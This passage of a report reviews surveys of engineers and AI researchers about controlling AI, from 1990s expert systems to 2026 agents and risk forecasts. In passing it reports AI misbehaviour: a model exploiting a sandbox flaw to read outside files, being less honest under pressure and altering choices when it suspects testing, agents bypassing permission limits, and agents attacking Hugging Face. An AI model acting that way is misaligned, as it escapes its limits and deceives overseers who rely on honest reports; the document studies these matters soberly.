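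A more than twelvefold fall is good evidence that developers can reduce a specific bad behaviour, but what caused it is unclear. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) also lists improvements in coding, reasoning and vision, and no one has compared two versions that differ only in their safety training. Progress was also uneven. Anthropic said that Mythos 5.1, the version in between, was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and an outside tester caught it exploiting a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside it. Such results are weaker because models often suspect that they are being tested. cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) points out that this suspicion influenced a substantive choice in 43 per cent of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, and that the company gave little indication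 of how much the suspicion changed the model's behaviour.

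## Surveys of engineers who build and maintain systems

Most engineers who work with AI build and maintain products rather than run experiments on hidden objectives or emergent misalignment. Researchers have surveyed them about this work since about 1990. Developers of expert systems generally trusted their programs, although their testing was often weak. In 2019 machine-learning engineers were less likely than people working on other software to trust good test results. By 2025 most developers of agents kept tasks short and had people check the output.

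### Expert systems around 1990

NASA expected to use expert systems heavily on Space Station Freedom, a planned forerunner of the International Space Station. But it had written its rules for verification and validation (checking that a system matches its specification and does what people need) with ordinary software in mind. *Expert system verification and validation survey, delivery 4* (1990) describes a survey meant to find out how NASA and industry checked expert systems in practice.

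In *Knowledge-Based System V&V in the Space Station Freedom Program*, Kelley, Hamilton and Culbert reported answers from 70 people, 93 per cent of them developers. About three-quarters of their systems diagnosed faults or other problems, and a similar share were in aerospace. Seventy per cent were in operation and the rest were prototypes, although the difference was sometimes unclear. One respondent called a system "just a prototype but we have many users".

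Most respondents seemed comfortable with their control over the systems. Seventy-seven per cent said changes only occasionally caused unexpected behaviour. Among those with an opinion, 96 per cent thought their system was at least as reliable as typical conventional software, including 51 per cent who thought it was more reliable.

Respondents were less happy with the system's accuracy. Seventy-nine per cent had expected it to be at least as accurate as the human expert, but 62 per cent judged it less accurate. Three-quarters said it was less accurate than they had expected. These answers do not necessarily contradict the ones about reliability, since a program can run for months without a fault and still make worse diagnoses than a specialist. In *Experiences in Improving the State of the Practice in Verification and Validation*, French, Culbert and Hamilton wrote that they could not tell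 whether the systems were poor or people had expected too much. Either way, many developers had been too optimistic at the start.

Fifty-two per cent of the systems had no documented requirements. Some developers thought of requirements as a formal document that somebody had to approve before work could proceed, which they considered far too rigid for expert systems. Developers relied on the expert, who checked the rules in 59 per cent of cases. Without written requirements, an answer counts as correct if the expert accepts it. Kelley and colleagues noted that such heavy reliance on the expert might make it infeasible to check a system independently, either without that expert or with a different one.

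Testing was weaker than the questionnaire suggested. Forty-four per cent of respondents said they used structural testing, which means choosing test cases that exercise different parts of a program. But the researchers learned in interviews that many developers had tried to cover all the important rules without ever measuring whether they had. Nobody seemed to have tested how rules interacted. Developers who test each rule separately will miss faults like the one in the circuit-board program, where a correct new rule for printing labels changed the order of the boards.

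The 77 per cent figure is therefore less reassuring, because developers who did not test interactions may have missed some side effects of their changes. The systems were also fairly small. They took an average of 23 person-months to develop, and most were not part of a larger program. McDermott had likewise found R1 easy to change when it had several hundred rules, and XCON became hard to maintain only after years of growth.

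Some of the difficulty came from inexperience. Sixty-three per cent of respondents said they had trouble determining how much of a system their tests covered, but French and colleagues found that many did not know the existing techniques for measuring coverage. Many developers were specialists in fields such as flight control and had little programming experience. NASA responded by running training workshops.

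Training could not solve every problem, however. Kelley and colleagues reviewed the space station programme's 50 distinct requirements for checking software and judged that 34 could apply to expert systems without much trouble, while the other 16 were unusually difficult or impossible to meet. Five of the 16 depended on detailed written requirements, which expert-system projects rarely had. Another required developers to verify that a system was maintainable, but it was unclear what would make an expert system maintainable.

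Developers disagreed about how hard verification and validation was: 33 per cent said easy, 34 per cent medium, 27 per cent hard and 5 per cent impossible. All the users said it was hard, but there were only about five.

### Machine-learning engineers in 2019

*How does Machine Learning Change Software Development Practices?* (Wan, Xia and colleagues, 2019) compared machine-learning engineers with people who worked on other software. The researchers interviewed 14 engineers at three companies in Hangzhou, China, who had done both kinds of work, and turned the differences these engineers described into 31 statements. They then asked 342 people, 98 of whom worked on machine learning, how strongly they agreed that each statement described their own work.

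The researchers measured the difference between the groups with a statistic called Cliff's delta:

$$\delta = P(X > Y) - P(X < Y)$$

Here *X* is the rating from a randomly chosen machine-learning engineer and *Y* is the rating from a randomly chosen person in the other group. δ is 0 if everyone in both groups gives the same rating, and 1 if every machine-learning engineer agrees more strongly than everyone in the other group.

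| Statement, paraphrased | δ | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| It is easy to plan development tasks accurately | −0.32 | Yes |
| Good test results guarantee good performance in real use | −0.23 | Yes |
| Requirements should allow for performance getting worse over time | 0.29 | Yes |
| We use automated testing tools | 0.26 | Yes |
| Our requirements are uncertain | 0.10 | No |
| Our test results are hard to reproduce | 0.04 | No |
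| I have control over progress towards the target performance | 0.06 | No |

Machine-learning engineers had less faith in good test results. In the interviews, engineers said that a model's performance in use depends on how closely new data resemble the training data. In fraud detection, the data change because criminals keep looking for ways around the model. A good score can also result from a mistake. One junior developer's model scored 99 per cent because many of its test cases were also in its training data.

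Sometimes nobody knows all the right answers for a test set. A client gave one interviewee a test set with anomalies marked, but the interviewee could not tell how many the client had missed. If a model flags an unmarked case, it may have made an error or found an anomaly the client missed. *A Software Engineering Perspective on Engineering Machine Learning Systems* (2020), a review of research in this field, cites a 2019 survey by Ishikawa and Yoshioka in which engineers also reported difficulty judging test results.

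The larger survey did not support everything the interviewees had said. They thought requirements were less certain in machine learning, but respondents who worked in machine learning and those who did not gave nearly the same answers. Wan and colleagues suggest that a requirement can be definite even when the model's behaviour is uncertain. For example, a client may ask for 95 per cent accuracy, and the engineers may not know whether they can reach it until they have trained the model. The interviewees also believed that machine-learning teams used automated testing tools less often than other teams, but the machine-learning teams reported using them more.

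These results show how the groups differed, but not how many engineers trusted their tests. A difference of 0.23 is small on the researchers' own scale. The researchers told respondents that the study was about whether machine learning changes software development, which may have led them to exaggerate the differences. About three-quarters of the respondents lived in China.

Amershi, Begel and colleagues published a similar study of Microsoft, *Software Engineering for Machine Learning* (2019). They interviewed 14 people, mostly in senior positions, and sent a questionnaire to 4,195 members of the company's AI mailing lists. The 551 who replied described their difficulties in their own words, and the researchers sorted the answers into categories.

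The most common complaints were about finding, cleaning and managing data. Specification tied for fifth among the least experienced third of respondents and ranked around eighth among the others. Updating, evaluating and releasing models ranked 15th among the least experienced but 4th among the most experienced. Experience may make engineers more aware of these problems, but Amershi and colleagues thought it more likely that experienced people got the harder jobs.

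The researchers also describe how a change to one model can harm another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a voice assistant uses one model to turn speech into text and another to work out what the user wants. The speech model mishears 10 requests in 100, always in the same ways, and the second model has learned to interpret 8 of them correctly, so only 2 fail. Engineers then install a better speech model that mishears only 5 requests, but in new ways that the second model has not learned to handle, so 5 requests fail instead of 2.

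Sculley and colleagues at Google had described how adding an input changes the weights inside one model. Microsoft's engineers also had to deal with effects between models, sometimes across teams. Amershi and colleagues do not report how many engineers had this problem. They cited the Google paper, so it may have influenced what they noticed in the interviews.

Several respondents wanted models that were easier to interpret, or better ways to visualise what a model was doing. One described having a person look at the errors in a poorly performing category "and then hypothesize to figure out problem source". An expert-system developer could have printed the rules that had run. But no category devoted to explaining or debugging models was among the nine most common at any level of experience.

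### Developers of agents

In November 2026, *From Delegation to Action Approval* reported on 203 developers who used coding agents, half of them daily. About 38 per cent worked on production systems and 32 per cent on safety-critical ones. Most had probably not built an agent themselves. Their answers do not show whether they let agents work on the parts where a mistake would be dangerous. Half hoped that agents would make development less mentally demanding, which will be difficult if developers have to check every action closely.

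*LLM-driven design of physics-constrained constitutive models* (May 2026) explains why one team limits its agents' freedom. One agent, the Creator, proposes equations for how materials respond to forces, and another, the Inspector, checks them. The Creator cannot skip this check. Without it, about one in ten proposals violated the laws of physics, even with Claude Opus 4.7. The team considered it unsafe to let the Creator decide whether its work needed checking, but expected the right amount of freedom to depend on how reliable the models were.

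Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) conducted the most detailed survey of agent builders, *Measuring Agents in Production*. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people building agents. Their main results come from 86 responses about systems already in use or in a pilot.

Of the 60 people who answered a question about autonomy, 68 per cent said their agent took no more than about ten steps before a person intervened. Forty-seven per cent of agents took fewer than five. Research prototypes typically ran for longer.

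Limiting an agent's steps stops errors from accumulating. If an agent had a 98 per cent chance of getting each step right, and errors were independent, it would complete ten steps without a mistake 82 per cent of the time, but 100 steps only 13 per cent of the time. A person who checks after every ten steps can catch an error before the agent builds much on it.

However, some agents run for only a few steps because their task is short, not because engineers distrust them. For example, an agent might look up two documents, write a summary and hand it to an employee. The teams' reasons for limiting steps included unpredictable planning, the complexity of the problem and the need for quick answers.

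Thirty-one respondents said how they checked their agents' outputs, and they could choose more than one method. Twenty-three had people check them, 16 used another language model as a judge, and 13 used fixed rules. In the interviews, every team that used a model as a judge also had people check outputs. Some teams sent an expert the answers that the judge rated with low confidence, along with a random sample of the rest. The random sample is useful because the judge can be wrong even when its confidence is high.

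People did much of the checking because many tasks had no quick test. A programmer can run the code an agent writes, but a team whose agent handled insurance claims might learn of a mistake only when it cost money or delayed approval for a patient. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark (a set of tasks with known answers).

Pan and colleagues conclude that teams chose simple designs because they were reliable and quick to develop, not because the engineers lacked skill. Sixteen of the 20 teams fixed the main sequence of tasks in advance. The insurance agent, for example, always looked up the patient's coverage, reviewed whether the treatment was medically necessary, and then identified risks. It could decide how to do each task but not change the overall plan.

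Many teams limited what an agent could damage. Six gave their agents read-only access, so an agent could diagnose a fault in a system but an engineer had to fix it. Three tested agents' work in an isolated copy of the system. Another team gave each agent the same permissions as the person using it, but found that agents could sometimes get around the restrictions when tools or documents had conflicting permissions.

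Fourteen teams used models without any further training. A team that fine-tunes a model may have to do it again when the supplier releases a new version, whereas a prompt is easier to revise. But prompts also depend on how a particular model behaves, and some teams kept old models running because a newer one would break their system, even if it was better in general.

Prompts can also become hard to manage. About half of the 33 people who reported a length said their prompt had fewer than 500 tokens (words or pieces of words), but four said theirs had more than 10,000. The interviews suggest that prompts usually grow long as engineers add safeguards, exceptions and company policies. McDermott had warned in 1981 that adding knowledge bit by bit would make R1's rules convoluted. An engineer can read a long prompt, just as Digital's engineers could read XCON's rules, but may find it hard to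 tell how a new sentence will affect the rest.

Pan and colleagues studied agents that had reached users or at least a pilot. Their main results would leave out engineers whose company had given an agent more freedom and then abandoned it, and teams whose employers forbade interviews. The researchers finished collecting data before the incidents of 2026. Teams may since have allowed agents more steps because models improved, or fewer because of the attack on Hugging Face.

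### Comparing the answers

The table sets out the closest matches between the surveys. Percentages are of the people who answered each question.

| Subject | Expert systems, about 1990 (Kelley and colleagues) | Machine learning, 2019 | Agents, 2025 (Pan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 52% of systems had no documented requirements | Requirements about as certain as for other software (Wan and colleagues) | 79% wrote prompts by hand, some with a model's help |
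| Testing | 63% had trouble determining test coverage | Less trust in good test results than for other software (Wan and colleagues) | 15 of 20 teams had no benchmark |
| Checking by people | 59% had an expert check the rules | No comparable figure | 74% had people check outputs |
| Explanation | 10% said understandability was a problem | Not among the nine most common problems (Amershi and colleagues) | 1 of 29 ranked transparency and governance as the biggest problem |
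| Side effects of changes | 77% said changes only occasionally caused unexpected behaviour | Described but not counted (Amershi and colleagues) | Described but not counted |
| Reliability | 96% of those with an opinion thought their system at least as reliable as conventional software | No comparable figure | 11 of 29 ranked technical performance, including reliability, as the biggest problem |
| Limits on actions | No comparable figure | No comparable figure | 68% allowed about ten steps or fewer |

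The researchers asked different questions, so the row on reliability doesn't show whether engineers lost confidence between 1990 and 2025. NASA's respondents compared their system with ordinary software, while the agent developers ranked their problems. An engineer could consider an agent more reliable than most software and still rank reliability as the biggest remaining problem.

Questions about difficulties also tend to produce complaints. *Status Quo and Problems of Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning* (2023) asked engineers to describe up to three main problems in understanding a task and its requirements, and even an engineer whose last project went smoothly can think of three. To find out whether side effects have become more common, researchers would have to ask today's engineers, as NASA asked earlier ones, how often changes cause unexpected behaviour.

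Survey terms can mean different things to different people. NASA's researchers used "real-time performance analysis" to mean predicting how long a system would take to respond, but learned in interviews that many respondents thought it meant making the system fast enough. The questionnaire for Microsoft Research's *Software Engineering and AI* (2019) defined AI so broadly that it included any statistical modelling, so some of the answers may concern simple sales forecasts, which are much easier to understand than a neural network.

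The samples are also small and unrepresentative. If the 60 people who answered the question about steps were a random sample, the margin of error would be

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.68 \times 0.32}{60}} \approx 0.12$$

or 12 percentage points either way. For the 31 people who described how they checked outputs, it would be about 15 points. The true uncertainty is larger, because none of these surveys used a random sample of engineers. NASA's respondents worked mainly in aerospace, while Pan and colleagues found many of theirs through events connected with the University of California, Berkeley. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), researchers recruited 55 of their 80 respondents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They had to exclude nine others who gave too little evidence of having built an agent.

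All these surveys rely on engineers to describe their own work accurately. NASA's interviewers found much weaker testing than the questionnaire had suggested. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) instead directly examined the code, tests and documentation of 157 open-source agent projects. Researchers cannot easily do the same with the private systems that companies run for their customers.

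Explanation ranked low in surveys from all three eras, so its ranking is less likely to be an effect of wording. The low ranking does not mean that engineers could explain their systems. Expert-system developers could read the rules, so they may have had little reason to complain. Agent developers usually cannot inspect the models they rent, and may have focused on problems they could address. Only 29 agent developers ranked their problems, and the category that included explanation also covered bias and legal responsibility.

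People commonly relied on human judgement in both 1990 and 2025, but they checked different things. An expert who checked a set of rules could find a bad one before it affected anybody. Someone who checks an agent's outputs has no rules to read and has to keep checking as long as the agent is in use.

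## Surveys of AI researchers about advanced AI

Since 2012, surveys have asked AI researchers about systems far more capable than any that existed at the time, whereas surveys of engineers cover systems already in use. Between 2016 and 2022, researchers became more likely to say that giving such a system the right goals was an important and difficult problem. But when a team at University College London asked researchers in 2024 what worried them most, only a few per cent named control or human extinction.

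### The first baseline

The philosophers Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013 and reported the results in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016). They invited 549 people, and 170 replied (31 per cent). The typical respondent expected an even chance that machines would be able to do most human jobs by some time between 2040 and 2050. On average, respondents gave about a one-in-three chance that this would turn out badly or extremely badly for humanity.

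Answers to Müller and Bostrom's survey differed widely between groups. People from conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), the attempt to match the full range of human abilities, put the probability of an "existential catastrophe" at 24 per cent on average. The average was 8 per cent among the 29 people who replied from a list of the 100 most-cited AI authors. The overall average was 18 per cent, raised by the AGI conference groups, who made up 72 of the 170 respondents. Müller and Bostrom asked mainly about dates and consequences, so their results show little about which parts of control the respondents expected to fail.

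### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. It invited people who had recently published at two large conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and in 2023 it added authors from four other venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the last two surveys and compares them with the first. Different people answered each time, but the questions were nearly identical, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

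One group of questions begins with an argument by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. He argued that a system pursuing an objective will often push anything the objective leaves out to an extreme. Suppose a hospital tells an advanced AI to minimise the time patients wait for their medicines. If the objective does not mention safety, the system may do best by skipping the pharmacist's check. As Russell put it, "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". OpenAI's boat-racing program had the same problem, but Russell was concerned with systems that could do far more damage.

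Respondents then said whether this was an important problem, how hard it was, and how valuable it was to work on it now.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Russell's problem is very important or among the most important in the field | 39% | over half | 54% |
| It is harder or much harder than other problems in AI | 33% | over half | 57% |
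| Society should give AI safety research more priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |
| Median probability of an extremely good long-run outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Median probability of an extremely bad long-run outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Most of the increase in support for safety research came before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Support rose from 49 per cent in 2016 to 68 per cent in the 2022 survey, which closed in early August. That increase is too large to attribute to chance, even though only 167 people answered the question in 2016 and 263 in 2022.

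ChatGPT seems to have had more effect on researchers' forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive. In 2022, researchers collectively forecast an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. A year later, the date was 2047. But researchers who expect powerful AI sooner do not necessarily expect it to be more dangerous. The share who gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome fell from 48 to 38 per cent over the same period.

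Respondents also didn't generally think that working on Russell's problem now was more valuable than working on other problems in AI. Someone can consider a problem serious and still think it is too early to make progress on it, or that somebody else should do the work.

In 2023 Grace and colleagues added questions about prediction and explanation. They listed eleven traits and asked how likely it was that at least some of the most advanced systems in 2043 would have each one. In their preprint, they reported that 82 per cent of respondents thought it likely or very likely that some of these systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals. Sixty-nine per cent thought it likely or very likely that some would frequently behave in ways that surprise people.

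A chess program's owner may be delighted by a move that no person would have considered, so an unexpected method is not always a failure of control. Taking actions to gain power was the only trait that the median respondent rated as less than 50% likely. Many researchers therefore seem to have expected systems that developers could not predict, without expecting those systems to compete with people for control.

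Respondents judged how likely it was that users of typical state-of-the-art systems in 2028 would be able to know the "true reasons" for a system's choice, meaning an accurate and understandable account of how the system had reached it, whether or not the choice was a good one. Sixty-one per cent thought this unlikely or very unlikely, 20 per cent gave it roughly even odds, and about 20 per cent thought it likely or very likely.

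The median respondent gave an even chance that in 2043 at least some systems could be trusted to explain their actions accurately. This is not much more optimistic, since a single trustworthy system would satisfy the condition. Given these doubts, engineers are unlikely to have ranked explanation low among their problems because they had solved it.

Newspapers paid most attention to the results on extinction. Grace and colleagues asked each respondent one of three questions about the chance of AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median answer was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording. Still, 68 per cent of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of this group gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome.

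### Tool or agent

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind these disagreements. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and 111 (about 10 per cent) responded. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5, and Field checked which answers tended to go together.

| Statement, paraphrased | View it belongs to | Agreed |
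|---|---|---|
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | Controllable tool | 35% |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | Controllable tool | 37% |
| People generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI | Controllable tool | 43% |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | Uncontrollable agent | 51% |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | Uncontrollable agent | 77% |

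Field called one set of beliefs "AI as a controllable tool" and the other "AI as an uncontrollable agent". People who thought of AI as a tool also tended to want AGI sooner. These views are patterns in the answers, and Field did not count how many people held each one. Some people held parts of both. 77 per cent agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that people generally overstate them. If the same people rated both statements, at least 20 per cent agreed with both.

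Field also asked how well respondents knew certain terms from AI safety. Sixty-three per cent had never heard of *instrumental convergence* or had only heard the name. The term refers to the idea that systems with very different goals would have reason to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Fifty-eight per cent were equally unfamiliar with *scalable oversight*, which means methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, and a third were equally unfamiliar with the alignment problem.

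People who knew AI safety terms were less likely to think of AI as a controllable tool. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15 per cent agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Field suggests that some doubts about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

The evidence for this explanation is weak. Only 23 per cent of respondents, about 25 people, knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, so the 15 per cent of them who agreed were probably four people. Safety researchers also affect the comparison. Their average scores are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements, and their average of 1.29 on the off switch is too low for any of the seven to have agreed. If all seven knew the term, about 21 per cent of the others who knew it agreed. This is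 still well below 41 per cent, but it is based on fewer than 20 people.

The causation could also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about AI safety. Field gave each respondent one of four short texts, chosen at random, to test whether reading changed their opinions. Some argued that advanced AI was dangerous, while one was an ordinary magazine article about AI misuse. Opinions hardly changed after any of them. If unfamiliarity were the main cause of doubt, a clear summary by Russell might have made more difference. However, the reading took less than five minutes, and only 87 people got past this stage.

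Most respondents did not know the term "instrumental convergence", but many may have known the idea, since half agreed that advanced systems would develop a drive for self-preservation.

The statement about turning AIs off combines two abilities, noticing that an AI needs to be stopped and being able to stop it. OpenAI could stop its agents in July 2026 once its staff knew what they were doing, but by then the agents had already attacked Hugging Face. Respondents who agreed with the statement might have meant only that a company can cut the power, while those who disagreed might have doubted that the company would notice in time.

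### The UCL survey

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of AI researchers conducted between 20 June and 22 July 2024. The team emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online since 2020 and analysed 4,260 responses. The reported response rate of 7.6 per cent includes everyone who started the questionnaire, but the analysed responses came from only 4.3 per cent of those invited.

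The team asked people an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 who answered, 10.6 per cent mentioned malicious use, 9.9 per cent other misuse, 8.8 per cent misinformation and 7.1 per cent jobs. Fewer mentioned alignment and control (4.0 per cent), opaque "black box" models (3.8 per cent) or existential risk (3.4 per cent).

These percentages depend on how the team divided the subject. The researchers sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning each answer to as many as three. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the person who did most of the sorting acknowledges that subjective judgement shaped the categories. Several categories concern control in the broad sense used in this report. Alignment, black boxes, unreliable performance (4.0 per cent) and a lack of human oversight (1.9 per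 cent) together accounted for up to 13.7 per cent of answers, more than malicious use alone. But concerns about how people use AI were also spread over several categories, which together accounted for nearly 25 per cent.

Some of the answers about control concerned current models. One respondent worried that AI "can very confidently convey wrong information". Another complained that researchers "still lack a strong theoretical framework for what happens inside an AI". Someone who thinks extinction is far-fetched could easily share either concern.

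Respondents' worries varied with their views on AGI. Fifty-one per cent thought AGI was inevitable, and about 5 per cent of that group named existential risk or alignment as a worry, compared with 1 per cent of those who did not. Sceptics about AGI were far more likely to name hype.

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that their results support a theory from the sociology of technology, which predicts that the people closest to a technology are less certain about it than those one step removed. The answers varied, but the team did not measure how closely each person worked with advanced models, so the support is limited. Researchers were also more positive about AI than the British public. Eighty-seven per cent thought its benefits equalled or outweighed its risks, against 57 per cent of the public in an earlier survey.

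### Why the answers seem to conflict

In 2023, 38 per cent of the AI Impacts respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 per cent chance. In 2024, about 3 per cent of UCL's respondents named existential risk as their main worry. Both figures could be right. If 100 researchers all gave human extinction a 10 per cent chance and damaging misinformation a 95 per cent chance, all 100 might well name misinformation as their main worry.

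AI Impacts' own results fit this explanation. Grace and colleagues asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next 30 years, and 86 per cent of respondents chose "substantial" or "extreme" for the spread of false information. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals ranked seventh by the number of people who chose "extreme".

Fifty-five per cent of respondents also said that concerns about future AI risks were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. Some of them may have taken the risk of losing control seriously but disliked how the public talked about it.

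The wording of a question about probability can greatly affect the answer. The combined 2023 forecast gave an even chance that machines could do every human *task* by 2047, and the same chance that they could do every human *occupation* by 2116. Grace and colleagues found this gap surprising, since occupations consist of tasks. They also cite a study in which college graduates estimated the risk of AI causing human extinction. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* reports that the median answer was 5 per cent when people gave a percentage. When they gave odds after looking at examples of rare events such as lightning strikes, the median was about 750,000 times lower, or roughly 1 in 15 million.

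AI researchers are used to working with numbers, so they may be less easily influenced, but their answers were not entirely consistent either. When Grace and colleagues asked about AI causing extinction or a similar loss of power, 47 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance. When they asked another group about the same outcomes resulting specifically from people's inability to control AI, the figure was 51 per cent. Loss of control is only one way AI could lead to extinction, so the second figure should have been no higher than the first. The difference is small enough to be chance, but mentioning control did not lower the estimates.

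Critics have objected to these questions. Machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that he doubted most respondents were "performing a careful risk analysis". Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam complained that the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that AI Impacts treated researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and that asking for a probability conceals how uncertain and varied researchers' opinions are.

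Dietterich's objection is strongest against using the figures to estimate the actual danger. Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. Even a bad forecast can be good evidence of what someone believes, but a person who had never considered the chance of extinction may have invented a number on the spot. Only about 10 per cent of respondents said they had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI. Russell's problem is a better test of belief, because respondents judged an argument they had just read and did not have to estimate a probability.

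Open-ended questions elicit whatever people have been discussing lately, and they don't capture a respondent's second or third worry. An engineer who worries most about fraud but also thinks that nobody can control advanced AI would count only under fraud.

Grace replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the group's methods are substantially stronger than is typical for surveys of AI researchers. AI Impacts paid its respondents and randomly varied the wording of many questions to see whether it affected the answers. Grace points out that UCL's survey was 53 per cent larger but had a response rate of about 4 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for AI Impacts in 2023. This is a fair criticism of UCL's sample, but a higher response rate does not reduce the bias that leading questions cause, so it does not fully answer O'Donovan and colleagues.

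The teams' interests may have influenced what they asked, and each team chose a format in which its main concern was likely to come up. AI Impacts received money from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both support work on catastrophic risks. UCL's team studies responsible innovation and argues that policymakers should focus on social harms instead of speculating about future risks.

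The people who ignored the invitations are another source of doubt. The AI ethics researcher Margaret Mitchell, who received one from AI Impacts and did not reply, suggested to Scientific American that junior people and those keen to be heard were more likely to take part. Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to estimates of extremely bad outcomes. They could not fully check whether worried people were keener to reply, but we can work out how much it would matter. Suppose a share *p* of all researchers gives at least a 10 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome, and these people are *k* times as likely to reply as everyone else. Their share among respondents will be

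$$s = \frac{kp}{kp + 1 - p}$$

In 2023, 38% of respondents held this view. If worried researchers were twice as likely as others to reply, the share among all researchers would be about 23%. If they were three times as likely, it would still be about 17%. A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* thinks a threefold difference is implausible, because the invitation mentioned only "progress in AI".

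The same formula applies to UCL's survey. If people whose main worry was existential risk had been half as likely as others to reply, their true share would still be under 7 per cent. Uneven response therefore cannot explain much of the difference between the surveys, which is probably mostly due to differences in the questions.

The two surveys were less than a year apart, so timing explains little of that difference. Timing matters more for judging what researchers thought by the end of 2026, because all these respondents answered before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. In July 2025, replying to AlexChalk (2025) in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, Grace wrote that results from a 2024 survey "should be out soon", but those respondents also answered before the attack.

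The incidents might have changed researchers' opinions on how fast AI should develop. In 2023, 35 per cent of respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 39 per cent said the same of faster progress. Petitions such as *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,171 AI company employees signed, cannot show whether that balance has changed, because they leave out everyone who saw them and disagreed.

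Two expert panels published results in 2026, but their figures are hard to compare with these surveys. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts estimated that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. A financial loss of $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe, which makes these estimates seem far more alarming than the AI Impacts figures.

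The other panel used a much higher threshold, the death of 10 per cent of the world's population. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that experts thought such a catastrophe was about five times as likely if AI progressed rapidly as if it progressed slowly. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress would leave less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would first frighten governments into acting. The institute finished collecting these forecasts in June 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face.

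## Public statements and changes of mind since 1960

Surveys seldom record why researchers hold their opinions, but well-known practitioners have explained their views on controlling AI since 1960, in articles, talks and open letters. Most of those who became more worried said AI had become capable sooner than they expected. They did not usually say they had once thought a very capable system would be easy to control.

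### Wiener and Samuel

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacked the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. One of his main examples was a program that learned to play checkers. It scored each possible move using a weighted sum of factors such as pieces gained and freedom to move. From time to time it stopped playing and looked for the weights that best matched the games it had recorded as wins. After 10 to 20 hours it could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener concluded that such machines escape the "completely effective control" of their makers.

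Wiener's argument was partly about speed, and it did not require machines to have wishes of their own. He accepted that people might eventually understand anything a machine did, but possibly long after it had finished. An off switch does not solve this problem, because the operator has to know when to use it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are healthy but who cannot stand up because the nerves don't report the body's position. If a machine takes ten actions a minute and its owners need three days to notice a fault, it will have taken 43,200 actions by the time they notice.

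When people cannot step in, the outcome depends on the goal they gave the machine at the start. Wiener imagined a bottle factory, programmed for maximum output, that bankrupts its owner by making bottles he can't sell. He also expected armies to train machines on war games, because getting enough experience from real nuclear war would probably leave no survivors. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win by those rules and destroy the country.

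Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the best-known checkers program, replied in the same journal that September. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will (quoted in Today in Science History, *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, either specified in advance or derived from those by rules the programmer also specified.

A program like Samuel's is a good test of both arguments. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it gives a move 3 points for each piece gained and 1 point for each extra square opened up. Move A gains a piece and move B opens two squares, so the program chooses A, by 3 points to 2. After many games it raises the value of an extra square to 2 points, and now it chooses B, by 4 to 3. Samuel supplied the factors, the aim of winning and the procedure for adjusting the points, so he could fairly say that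 the new choice followed from his instructions. But he didn't choose B himself, and to learn that the program would, he would have had to work through the games by hand or run the program and watch.

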